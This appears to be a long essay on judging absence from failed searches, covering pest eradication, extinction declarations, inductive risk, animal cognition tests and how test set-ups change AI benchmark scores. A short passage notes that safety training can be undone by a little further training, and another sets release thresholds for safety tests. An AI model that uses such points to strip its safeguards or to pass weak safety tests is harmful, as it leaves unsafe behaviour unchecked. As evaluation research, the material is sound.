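Ramsey and colleagues list three sources for the prior: expert opinion, the results of similar programmes, and computer simulations of the killing effort. They give the example of two identical islands. A team covers the first completely with rat bait but leaves large gaps on the second. Teams then search both islands equally well and find no rats. If the priors are 90% and 50%, and the searches have 80% sensitivity, the probability that the rats have gone is 98% on the first island and 83% on the second.

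Past results provide a rough prior. Ramsey and colleagues cite a database of more than 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive species from islands, of which 1,081, or about 70%, succeeded. With a prior of 70%, a team needs a search sensitivity of 88% to be 95% sure of success. The database may overstate the success rate, because some of the successes may be undiscovered false absences and teams may be less likely to report failures. The average is also a poor guide to an unusual island or a poorly run programme.

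For a native species, the prior should reflect the threats it faces. Soto-Azat and colleagues reported that one or both species of Darwin's frog had apparently disappeared from 24 places, 20 of which had moderate to severe damage from human activity. Timber companies had replaced much of the native forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. This damage makes extinction more plausible before anyone considers the failed search. But habitat loss doesn't fully explain why the northern species vanished from its whole range, so some of the threats it faced remain unidentified.

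The prior must not include evidence from the search itself. If an expert puts the probability that rats are gone at 90% partly because the search found none, using that 90% as the prior counts the search twice. To avoid this, a team should write down its prior before it sees the results. Ramsey and colleagues use the probability of absence before the confirmation search begins.

### Does the prior decide the answer?

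Critics of Bayesian methods object that researchers can choose a prior to get the conclusion they want, and the Tasmanian foxes show that this is a real danger. Caley and Barry cite a list on which two of three introductions of foxes to islands had succeeded, and suggest a prior of 0.5 to 0.8 that foxes persisted in Tasmania. This gives a probability of 0.3 to 0.6 that foxes were still there at the end of 2012, which is too wide a range to settle whether they were.

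An apparently neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem. Caley and Barry also fitted a model that estimated the population's yearly chances of survival and detection, using fairly flat priors that ruled out only the extremes. But a population that might easily die out in any given year will probably not last 12 years, and these priors implied only a 1.8% chance that foxes would still be present at the end. The carcasses raised this to 6.2% by ruling out many of the earlier extinction dates that the priors had made likely.

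Enough data can overcome a poor prior. *Are extinction opinions extinct?* tests one method on sightings of the Barbary lion. With data only up to 1953, priors for extinction of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gave extinction dates of 1936, 1931 and 1924. The 1924 date is impossible because a sighting in 1925 was certain. With the full record, all three priors gave 1954.

A searcher who can't wait that long can report the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the prior. For an eradication search it is 1 − S. Readers can then apply their own priors, or the searcher can do it for them:

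| Prior probability of absence | After a search with 53% sensitivity | With 90% sensitivity | With 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 70% | 83% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

People who disagreed before the weakest search will still disagree after it, but after the strongest, even someone who began 80% sure that the pest was present should think it is probably absent. The prior can therefore decide the conclusion only when the search is too weak to do so. Reporting results for a range of priors shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior, whereas a single figure of 95% could come from a good search or from an optimistic prior.

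The likelihood ratio also involves judgement, and different assumptions can change the results even when the carcass data stay the same. When Caley and Barry allowed the number of foxes to rise or fall over time, instead of assuming constant chances of survival and detection, the probability that foxes persisted rose from 6.2% to 26.9%. It was 40.7% when they assumed that the foxes had arrived in 1999 instead of 2001. The longer period also raises the p-value of Solow's test from just under 0.05 to about 0.09.

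A later analysis of the same invasion, *Inferring the Distribution and Demography of an Invasive Species from Sighting Data*, estimated a probability of about 0.84 that the foxes were extinct at the end of 2013. Reducing the assumed rates of road and hunting kills by 10% lowered this to 0.77, because the lack of dead foxes was then weaker evidence of extinction. A searcher should therefore report results for a range of sensitivities as well as a range of priors.

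Researchers can also choose a cautious method. *On a conservative Bayesian method of inferring extinction* (2016) describes Alroy's first method as accurate but aggressive, because it often gives probabilities near zero or one. The newer method starts with a 50% prior for extinction and rarely gives a probability close to one. In simulations, its probabilities were accurate across many species taken together but seldom decisive for any single species. It therefore misses more absences, but the paper recommends it where wrongly inferring extinction would be dangerous.

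### Species that came back

Biologists have often been wrong about extinctions. In *The World's Rediscovered Species*, Scheffers, Yong and colleagues (2011) searched nearly 5,000 articles and websites and found 351 amphibians, birds and mammals rediscovered over 122 years. The species had been missing for 61 years on average, and one had been missing for 331.

Not all of these were false absences. Nobody had reported seeing 153 of the species since biologists collected the specimens used to describe them, and another 85 had gone unseen for an unusually long time. Scheffers and colleagues counted 106 as having been declared extinct, but they relied on the rediscovery reports for this and didn't require a formal declaration.

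Nobody knows how many informal declarations of extinction there have been, so the 106 can't be turned into an error rate. For comparison, the official international list in 2010 classed 240 other amphibians, birds and mammals as extinct. False absences are evidently common enough that a few decades without a sighting should not be taken as proof of extinction.

Most of the rediscovered species were hard to find. About 95% had ranges smaller than 50,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Costa Rica, and most lived in the tropics. Many had small populations. A species like this may be sighted only once or twice in a century even if it survives, and Solow's test has very little power with so few sightings. The number of rediscoveries also rose over the decades, even relative to the number of biologists describing new species, so growth in the number of biologists doesn't seem to be the only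 cause.

Even a determined search can miss a survivor. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* describes a snail from the Seychelles that exhaustive searches in 2005 and 2006 failed to find. Nobody had seen it since 1997, but it reappeared in 2014. If the searches had a combined sensitivity of 90%, and the surveyors had thought extinction and survival equally likely beforehand, they should have been 91% sure afterwards that the snail was extinct. In up to one in 11 such cases, the species would later turn up alive, so one reappearance doesn't show that 91% was too high.

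Researchers need to follow many species to find out whether such figures are too high. Of 100 species with a 95% probability of extinction, about five should still be alive, though some of those may die out before anyone finds them. If 20 of the 100 are found alive, the method overestimates the probability of extinction, because either the priors or the assumed search sensitivities are too high.

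Rediscoveries can also be mistaken. Observers may have seen an ivory-billed woodpecker in 2005, but Scheffers and colleagues note that nobody had confirmed a sighting since. The eradication formula assumes that sightings are never false, so any sighting reduces the probability of absence to zero. A doubtful sighting should reduce it by less, and how much less depends on how often observers report the species where it is known to be absent.

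## Setting the standard of proof by the cost of each error

An eradication team that is 91% sure the rats have gone still has to decide whether to stop laying bait. Being 91% sure may not be enough if a few surviving rats could wipe out a seabird colony, but it may be more than enough if survivors would do little damage and the bait is expensive. The team therefore has to weigh the harm of stopping while rats survive against the expense of laying bait after they have gone.

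### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether this weighing is part of a scientist's job. They call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out the argument in a form that can be broken into steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
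2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Both of Rudner's main examples are claims of absence. One is that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and the other is that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want to be much surer about the drug. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be, before exploding the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them this.

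The argument is narrower than the familiar complaints that scientists are biased or choose their topics for political reasons. Rudner thought defenders of value-free science had plausible answers to those complaints, since a scientist can try to reduce bias, and choosing a topic comes before the research. It is harder to argue that deciding the evidence is sufficient falls outside science.

The more harm a drug would do if it were toxic, the more evidence we should want before we call it safe. But that potential harm is no reason to think the drug is toxic.

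### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first step. He thinks scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on those probabilities.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Testers find no active virus in a sample, which makes it probable that the whole batch is free of it. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. A 1 in 1,000 chance of live virus might be low enough for the vet but much too high for the doctor. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the batch is clean, the standard of proof is too weak for the doctor, and if the scientist rejects it, the standard is too strict for the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for every user with less at stake. If the scientist reports the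 probability instead, the doctor and the vet can make their own decisions.

The problem is worse for a general scientific law, because people will use it in many ways and the harm from being wrong about it depends on the use.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 91% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 91%, and so has still made a value judgment. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counts the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also concedes that his view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

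In this exchange Jeffrey has the better of it.

A surveyor can report a figure of 91%, with a range around it, without treating it as settled. Rudner's point matters more when the figure depends on choices that its users never see.

### Choices that come before the probability

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists make such choices throughout their work. Her example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours.

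Pathologists have evaluated the same slides of the female rats' livers three times. Among the 50 rats on the middle dose, they counted 20 with tumours in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. The paper industry requested the 1990 evaluation, in which seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulation may then be too weak. Classing them all as cancers will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for needless controls. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally spread their errors evenly across treated and untreated rats. But in this study the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from rats given those doses.

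The study also led to a dispute about whether dioxin has a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, so some scientists concluded that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. Douglas points out that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal an extra cancer in one rat in 100. A dose with that effect would cause about 10,000 extra cancers in a million animals, but there is a 61% chance that it would cause none in a group of 50 (0.99⁵⁰). Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

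A bigger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year cancer study with 200 rats costs about $3 million. Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the foreseeable consequences of error at each of these stages. Regulators can't do this for them, because regulators never learn which slides were borderline. She makes an exception for research such as the physics of atom beams, where a mistake is unlikely to affect anyone outside the field.

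Douglas is right that a probability can have such choices built into it. The team on Rota halved the detection rate from Guam before it calculated anything. But letting each scientist adjust privately for the consequences of error is risky. If the pathologist leans towards caution and the regulator then adds a safety margin, they count the same concern twice, and neither knows how large the combined adjustment is. It is usually better to report the results twice, once with the borderline slides counted as cancers and once with them counted as harmless. This leaves the choice to the regulator, as Jeffrey wanted. It works for a few large choices but not for the hundreds of small ones in any study, so part of Douglas's conclusion still holds.

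In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which they must report their results. For instance, an adviser who must choose between "absent" and "possibly present" has to decide where one label ends and the other begins.

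### From costs to a standard of proof

Someone has to make the decision, whether or not it is the scientist. Suppose that after a failed search the probability that the target is present is P. Declaring absence then has an expected cost of P times the cost of a false absence. Declining to declare it has an expected cost of 1 − P times the cost of a missed absence. Declaring absence is at least as cheap when

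P / (1 − P) ≤ 1 / L

where L is the loss ratio, the cost of a false absence divided by the cost of a missed absence. In words, the searcher should declare absence once the odds of presence to absence have fallen to 1/L. This is the same as requiring a probability of absence of at least L/(L + 1).

If newts are as likely as not to live in a pond, and each visit has a 30% chance of finding them, every blank visit multiplies the odds of presence by 0.7. With L = 10, the surveyor needs seven blank visits, which bring the odds down to 0.08. With L = 100, it takes 13. For any prior odds of presence O₀ and detection probability p, the number of visits is

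n = ln(L × O₀) / −ln(1 − p)

rounded up, or zero if L × O₀ is 1 or less.

| Loss ratio | Probability of absence needed | Visits if presence starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 91% | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 100 | 99% | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 16 | 20 | 24 |

If wrongly concluding that something is absent becomes ten times as harmful, the search needs only six or seven more visits. People who disagree widely about how harmful each error is may therefore disagree much less about how long to search.

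The table also shows that using the same α everywhere is a mistake because it makes a surveyor least careful about false absences where newts are most likely. A surveyor who always searches until the chance of a miss is 5% is acting as if L were 80 at a pond that starts with a 20% chance of newts, 20 at one that starts with a 50% chance, and 5 at one that starts with an 80% chance.

A surveyor can use the rule without choosing the loss ratio L. Starting from even odds, after seven blank visits, declaring absence is justified for anyone whose loss ratio is 12 or less. After 13 blank visits, the limit is about 103. A report could state this limit and the assumptions behind it, and the doctor and the vet in Jeffrey's example could each compare it with their own loss ratios.

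More visits don't always help, because they can all miss the target for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance of that and the odds of presence start at even, no number of blank visits can bring them below 1 to 10. A surveyor with a loss ratio of 100 needs odds below 1 to 100 to declare absence, so repeating the visits would never be enough.

Some statisticians would object that nobody knows the prior odds. Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for such cases, which picks the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. If a missed absence counts as a loss of 1, a surveyor who plans to declare absence after n blank visits has a worst expected loss of L × 0.7ⁿ, which arises if the newts are present. One who plans never to declare absence has a worst expected loss of 1, which arises if they are absent. Between these two plans, minimax favours declaring absence when 0.7ⁿ is below 1/L. Jeffrey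 objects that minimax amounts to assuming that nature is out to get you. In this case it gives the same answer as a 50% prior, which is too pessimistic for a pond where newts are unlikely and too optimistic for one where they are common.

### The same rule for AI tests

Kaur derives an equivalent threshold for tests of AI models. There, a false absence means releasing an unsafe model and a missed absence means an unnecessary delay. The evidence is strong enough for release when its likelihood ratio is no more than

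1 / (L × prior odds)

where the prior odds are the odds that the model is unsafe.

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts at even odds, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Kaur calculates how many prompts a model would have to answer without a harmful response for the results to favour half a given harm rate over the full rate by that much. The number is 915 if the full rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts, so it could meet the regulator's standard only for the 1% rate.

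The threshold depends on the prior odds as much as on the loss ratio. If a developer starts with odds of only 1 to 100 that the model is unsafe, the threshold with L = 100 is 1, and the rule permits release without any testing. A large L therefore does not protect against an optimistic prior. Kaur recommends that evaluators publish the prior odds and the loss ratio with the result, so that readers can see which one determined the verdict.

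L also depends on whose losses it includes. A developer bears most of the losses from a delay, but other people may bear most of the harm from a dangerous release. A developer who counts only its own losses will arrive at a lower L than a regulator who counts everyone's, and will accept weaker evidence.

### When to stop searching

A searcher can use the loss ratio to decide whether to declare absence on the evidence so far. The ratio is not enough to decide whether to search again, because that depends on the time and money another search would take.

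In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) call the idea of being sure that an invasive plant has gone "fanciful", because surveyors overlook plants and seeds survive in the soil. They propose that managers stop looking when the expected costs of continuing outweigh the expected benefits, and they derive the number of consecutive years without a find after which stopping gives the lowest net expected cost.

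A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a yearly survey costs $5,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a weed that is still there. If the team gives up too early, the weed will spread and do $1 million of damage, but if the team finds it, removing it costs very little. When the probability of presence is P, one more survey prevents an expected loss of

P × 0.3 × $1,000,000

This is worth more than $5,000 as long as P is above about 1.7%. Starting from even odds, the team should stop after 12 blank surveys. It should stop after five if each survey cost $50,000, and after 18 if each cost $500. Here the cost of a missed absence is the money spent surveying a place with no weeds.

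A weed may also die out on its own. If surviving plants have a 20% chance of disappearing each year, the probability of presence falls below 1.7% after seven years without a detection instead of 12. Regan and colleagues' method therefore needs estimates of both the weed's persistence and its detectability. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* notes that both are often hard to estimate, and instead uses Solow's method to predict presence from the pattern of past sightings.

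Managers often use simpler rules, such as declaring success after two years without a detection or waiting as long as seeds of that kind usually survive. A two-year rule doesn't account for how good the searches were. Two blank years lower the probability of presence from 50% to 1% if each year's searching has a 90% chance of finding survivors, but only to 33% if that chance is 30%.

Regan and colleagues also criticise managers who wait until the probability of presence falls to 1% or 5%, because these thresholds are just as arbitrary if nobody has compared them with the costs. In the example, a 5% threshold is too lax when a survey costs $5,000 and too strict when it costs $50,000.

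Fixed rules do have the advantage of being hard to bend. A team that has run out of money can persuade itself that a false absence would do less damage than it first estimated, but not that one year of searching meets a two-year requirement. A programme can keep much of this advantage by using the consequences of each error to set the number of surveys at the start, then sticking to that number.

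### Costs that nobody can price

The damage a weed does to crops has a rough price. Any figure for L will be contestable when the loss is a species, or public trust in the people who declared it extinct, because these losses have no such price.

The decision often doesn't require an exact value of L. After 20 blank visits from even odds, declaring the pond free of newts is justified for any L up to about 1,250, so two people who put L at 100 and 1,000 should both accept the declaration. After ten visits the limit is about 35, and both should want more visits. A more precise estimate of L matters only when its plausible values fall on both sides of the limit.

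This approach fails if someone treats a false absence as infinitely bad, because eradication teams would then have to bait every island forever. Money spent on one island can't be spent on another, so even a team that cares only about wildlife has to give L a finite value.

### Declaring a species extinct

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains the Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. Most of its categories have numerical criteria, such as the size of a population or how fast it is shrinking. The category "extinct" has only a definition, that there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", which leaves open how much doubt is reasonable.

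*Understanding the drivers of expert opinion when classifying species as extinct* (Roberts, Hinsley and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which declaring a living species extinct can do harm. In the "Romeo error", conservationists give up on the species and it dies out for lack of help. The error is named after Shakespeare's Romeo, who takes the sleeping Juliet for dead and kills himself, after which she does the same. In the "Lazarus effect", somebody finds the species again and the public loses trust in conservationists.

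The Romeo error is unusual because its consequences can conceal it. If a species dies out after experts declare it extinct, the declaration becomes true, and nobody may learn that it was false when they made it. A count of rediscovered species includes the Lazarus cases but omits these, so it understates how often experts have declared extinction too early.

Waiting too long to declare a species extinct also wastes conservation money and makes the extinction rate look lower than it is, as Akçakaya, Keith and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inferring extinctions III*. Roberts and colleagues give the example of the ivory-billed woodpecker, whose supposed rediscovery diverted money from other conservation work. They also report that Akçakaya and colleagues consider listing a living species as extinct the worse mistake, which implies an L above 1.

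The Red List also lets assessors tag a critically endangered species as "possibly extinct" if it has in all probability died out but there is still a slight chance that it survives. The species is not listed as extinct until adequate surveys have failed to find it.

Akçakaya and colleagues propose a framework for choosing among the three verdicts, with thresholds for the probability of extinction that depend on the costs and benefits of each. Some made-up costs show how two thresholds arise:

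| Verdict | Cost if the species is alive | Cost if it is extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Extant | 0 | 2 |
| Possibly extinct | 1 | 1 |
| Extinct | 20 | 0 |

With only the first and last verdicts, L is 10, and assessors should list the species as extinct once the probability of extinction passes 91%. The middle verdict, "possibly extinct", always costs 1, so it is better than "extant" when the probability of extinction is above 50% and better than "extinct" when it is below 95%. Adding this verdict therefore makes assessors slower to declare extinction, but lets them acknowledge a probable extinction much sooner.

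The middle verdict, "possibly extinct", is useful only if people act on it differently than they would on "extinct" or "extant". If funders treat it as "extinct" and stop paying for surveys, it can cause a Romeo error even though no one has declared the species extinct. If they treat it as "extant", it saves no money.

The IUCN publishes guidance on how to apply its categories, and researchers have proposed two ways to calculate the probability that a species is extinct, one from the threats it faces and the other from sightings and surveys. Assessors must still decide how high that probability should be before they classify the species as extinct.

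### What the experts weigh

In 2018, Roberts and colleagues surveyed the IUCN's specialist groups to learn how experts judge extinction without numerical criteria. Of the 674 respondents, 617 gave usable answers, and 71% of those 617 had helped assess species for the Red List. In each of 12 questions, respondents compared three imaginary species and either picked the one most likely to be extinct or said that none was.

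The species differed in five ways, and all five affected the answers. Experts were more likely to consider a species extinct if there was good information about it, if nobody had seen it for a long time, if its population had been falling fast, if it was easy to detect and if it had little habitat left. In the simplest statistical model, information quality had the largest weight (1.30), followed by population decline (0.93) and time since the last sighting (0.92). These weights aren't quite comparable, because information was either "poor" or "good" while decline and time each had three levels.

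Most of this is sensible, because each of these factors bears on either the strength of the failed search or the prior. But the experts disagreed widely about how to weigh the quality of the information. If their weights follow a bell curve, the spread that Roberts and colleagues report implies that between a quarter and a third of them, unlike the majority, were more inclined to consider a species extinct when information was poor. An assessor who does this treats a weak search as stronger evidence of extinction than a good one.

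The survey covered evidence, not costs, so it can't show what loss ratio the experts had in mind. One hint is that experts on birds and mammals were less willing overall to consider a species extinct. Roberts and colleagues suggest that declaring the loss of a much-loved animal may be too politically sensitive, which would amount to a higher L for popular species. Or these experts may expect living birds and mammals to turn up eventually.

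The slender-billed curlew, a migratory wading bird, was one of the popular species. The last confirmed sighting was in 1995, and the IUCN listed it as extinct in 2025. Whether 30 years was too long to wait depends on the loss ratio L and on how often living curlews would have produced a confirmed sighting. Suppose extinction and survival were equally likely just after the 1995 sighting. If surviving curlews had a 20% chance of a confirmed sighting each year, an assessor with a loss ratio of 100 should have listed the species in 2016. If the chance was 10%, the same assessor should wait until 2039, and the 2025 listing was justified only for loss ratios up to about 24.

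## When failure to perform is not lack of ability

The traps on Cocos Island hardly ever caught the snakes there, and more trapping would not have made up for that. Tests of ability can fail in the same way, because an animal may have no reason to do what the experimenter wants, and an AI model may refuse the task or stop following it halfway through. Repeating the test reduces sampling error but does not improve the set-up.

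### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply the distinction to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this ability when he makes mistakes because he is distracted or the room is badly lit.

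Kevin could also succeed without the ability. He may have memorised which of these vases are forgeries, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be shabbier. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers assume that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. To exclude lucky successes, they define a model as able to do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without claiming that models want anything.

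Testers check whether a model is trying to add by varying the question. If it is trying, its answer should change when they replace 23 with 24, but not when they replace "+" with "plus". They discard the outputs that weren't attempts, calculate the success rate for the rest, and repeat this under several sets of conditions.

Counting refusals as failures can reverse a verdict about a model's ability. If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests and gets eight of the other ten right, its overall success rate is only 8%, but its success rate on the requests it attempts is 80%. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the 80% is the relevant figure, but they warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts, and this model made only ten.

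They also acknowledge several difficulties. The test for trying doesn't suit tasks such as translation, where any change to the text may change the right answer. A harder case is a model whose safety training works so well that it never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that training has removed the ability. One possible repair is to count a model as able only if some action leading to success is practically available to it. For a language model, availability depends on how probable the relevant outputs are, so the repaired definition would depend partly on how often the model tries.

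The main difficulty for claims of absence is the phrase "some set of conditions". Testers can show that a model has an ability by finding one set-up in which it reliably succeeds, but to show that it lacks the ability they would have to rule out every set-up, and they can only try a few. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* instead classifies tasks by the model's probability of success within a computing budget. Testers can check this, but a model that always refuses would count as unable to do the task.

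Failures can also come from steps before or after the one testers care about. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a diagnosis, because the wording may be ambiguous or the scoring program may misread the answer. Repeating the item won't help if the program misreads it every time.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) separates failure at a task from failure at its prerequisites. For example, a model must read the bars in a chart before it can average them. Testers compare the model's unaided performance with its performance when given correct readings and when given false ones. If the model fails unaided but succeeds with the correct readings, the problem was in reading the chart. The model will still give a wrong average to a user who can't supply those readings.

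### Elephants and mirrors

In the mark test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal uses the mirror to touch the mark, researchers usually take this as evidence that it recognises itself. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants had shown no self-recognition. Their mirror was relatively small and well out of reach of their trunks.

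Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, assumed that an animal has to explore a mirror before understanding it. They tested three female elephants at the Bronx Zoo with a mirror almost 2.5 metres high and wide, which the elephants could touch. Two tried to climb the wall to look behind the mirror. The three spent 19%, 38% and 50% of their time close to the mirror when it was uncovered, and about 3% or less when it was covered. One used her trunk to pull her ear towards the mirror.

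For the mark test, keepers painted a visible cross on one side of each elephant's head and an invisible one on the other. The invisible cross controlled for the smell and feel of the paint. On the first day, an elephant called Happy touched her head 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it. All 12 touches were on or near the visible cross. The other two elephants failed, and Happy didn't touch the mark in any later test.

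In some studies, fewer than half of chimpanzees pass the mark test, even though researchers generally accept that chimpanzees can recognise themselves. If half of all elephants would pass a good test, two elephants would both fail 25% of the time. If only a third would pass, the proportion that passed at the Bronx Zoo, both would fail 44% of the time. The 1989 study therefore had a small sample as well as a doubtful set-up, and testing more elephants would have fixed only the sample size.

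The 2006 study doesn't prove that the mirror caused the different result, because Plotnik and colleagues didn't compare the large mirror with a small, distant one, and the two studies tested different elephants. The researchers also couldn't test the elephants with a visible mark and a covered mirror, because each elephant had a companion that might have paid attention to the mark.

Scientists still dispute the result. According to *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, they unequivocally accept only the evidence for chimpanzees and, to a lesser degree, orangutans.

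Dale and Plotnik (2017) tested elephants without mirrors in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*. The elephants had to stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to an experimenter, which they could do only after getting off the mat. They got off significantly more often than in control trials where they didn't need to. This suggests that elephants understand when their own bodies are in the way, although an animal could understand that without recognising itself in a mirror.

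Researchers also disagree about what the mark test measures. *Through the looking glass* points out that carrion crows fail it, although they show the same behavioural and electrical signs of conscious perception as humans. A crow's failure may be good evidence that it doesn't recognise its reflection but poor evidence that it isn't conscious.

### What chimpanzees know about seeing

In experiments published in 1996, Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees avoided begging from someone whose back was turned, but they often begged as readily from a person with a bucket over their head as from one who could see them. The obvious conclusion was that the chimpanzees didn't understand what it means for someone to see.

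*Japanese Macaques' (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective* reports a similar pattern in tests of primates with cooperative humans. The animals use the direction of a person's body and face but are not very sensitive to whether the eyes are open.

Critics objected that these tests put chimpanzees in an odd situation. *Gaze following* explains that chimpanzees are so competitive that they would rarely tell one another where food is, so they may not expect help from a human either. In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues turned the task into a contest between two chimpanzees, in which a barrier hid one of two pieces of food from the dominant animal. Subordinates preferred the hidden piece.

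They did so even before the dominant began to approach the other piece, according to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access*. Some waited until the dominant had left or was facing away before taking the food. In one condition, the experimenters released the dominant later than the subordinate, so that the subordinate couldn't simply react to the dominant's movements.

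The new test replaced a human partner with a chimpanzee, begging with fetching, and cooperation with rivalry, so it can't show which change mattered. The human partner may not have been the whole problem. *Japanese Macaques’ (Macaca fuscata) sensitivity to human gaze and visual perspective* also describes studies of spontaneous begging and calling in which chimpanzees did distinguish a person with open eyes from one with closed eyes. The cooperative tests mostly used captive animals trained to make gestures, such as pointing, that are not natural to them.

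*Vicarious representation* reports that some scientists disputed the food experiment, but others have replicated it with better controls. One objection was that subordinates might simply avoid any food a dominant had looked at, which researchers call the "evil eye" hypothesis. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes how Kaminski and colleagues tested this with three buckets, two of which held food. Two chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide one piece, but only one, the subject, saw where the other piece went. If the rival had already chosen a bucket, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the piece the rival knew about. If the subject chose first, it had no reason to avoid either piece. The paper concludes that this ruled out the evil eye hypothesis.

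The main dispute now is about how much chimpanzees understand. Sceptics still say that a rule about others' behaviour could explain the results. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who think chimpanzees have a "theory of mind" in the broad sense of understanding some mental states, but probably do not understand that others can have false beliefs.

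The food experiment left intact the finding that chimpanzees beg from people who can't see them, but it undermined the inference from that finding to a general lack of understanding. On Harding and Sharadin's approach, an ability that appears only in competition is still an ability. But a keeper who wants to know whether a chimpanzee will notice that her eyes are shut would learn more from the begging tests.

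### How the set-up changes an AI model's score

AI testers can change a model's measured ability through prompts, tools, further training and computing budget. Harding and Sharadin argue that some changes affect how often the model attempts the task and others affect how often its attempts succeed. Adding solved examples to a prompt helps the model identify the task, so the model attempts it more often. Getting the model to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed.

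They also argue that safety training usually leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and makes it less likely to use the harmful ones. A small amount of further training can undo the effect. Refusals are therefore weak evidence of what someone who can retrain the model could get from it. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new model. But if very little training produces an ability, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computing required.

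A larger computing budget can also pay for more attempts, which helps a user who can recognise a correct answer.

Recent tests on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, show how much the set-up can matter. The benchmark scores models by how efficiently they solve the games compared with people. The harness, the software that connects the model to the games, determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

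OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but its explanation was specific enough for others to test.

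ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then used two harnesses to test a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on unpublished games. It reported both sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

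| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort in both, the gap is about 36 percentage points. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

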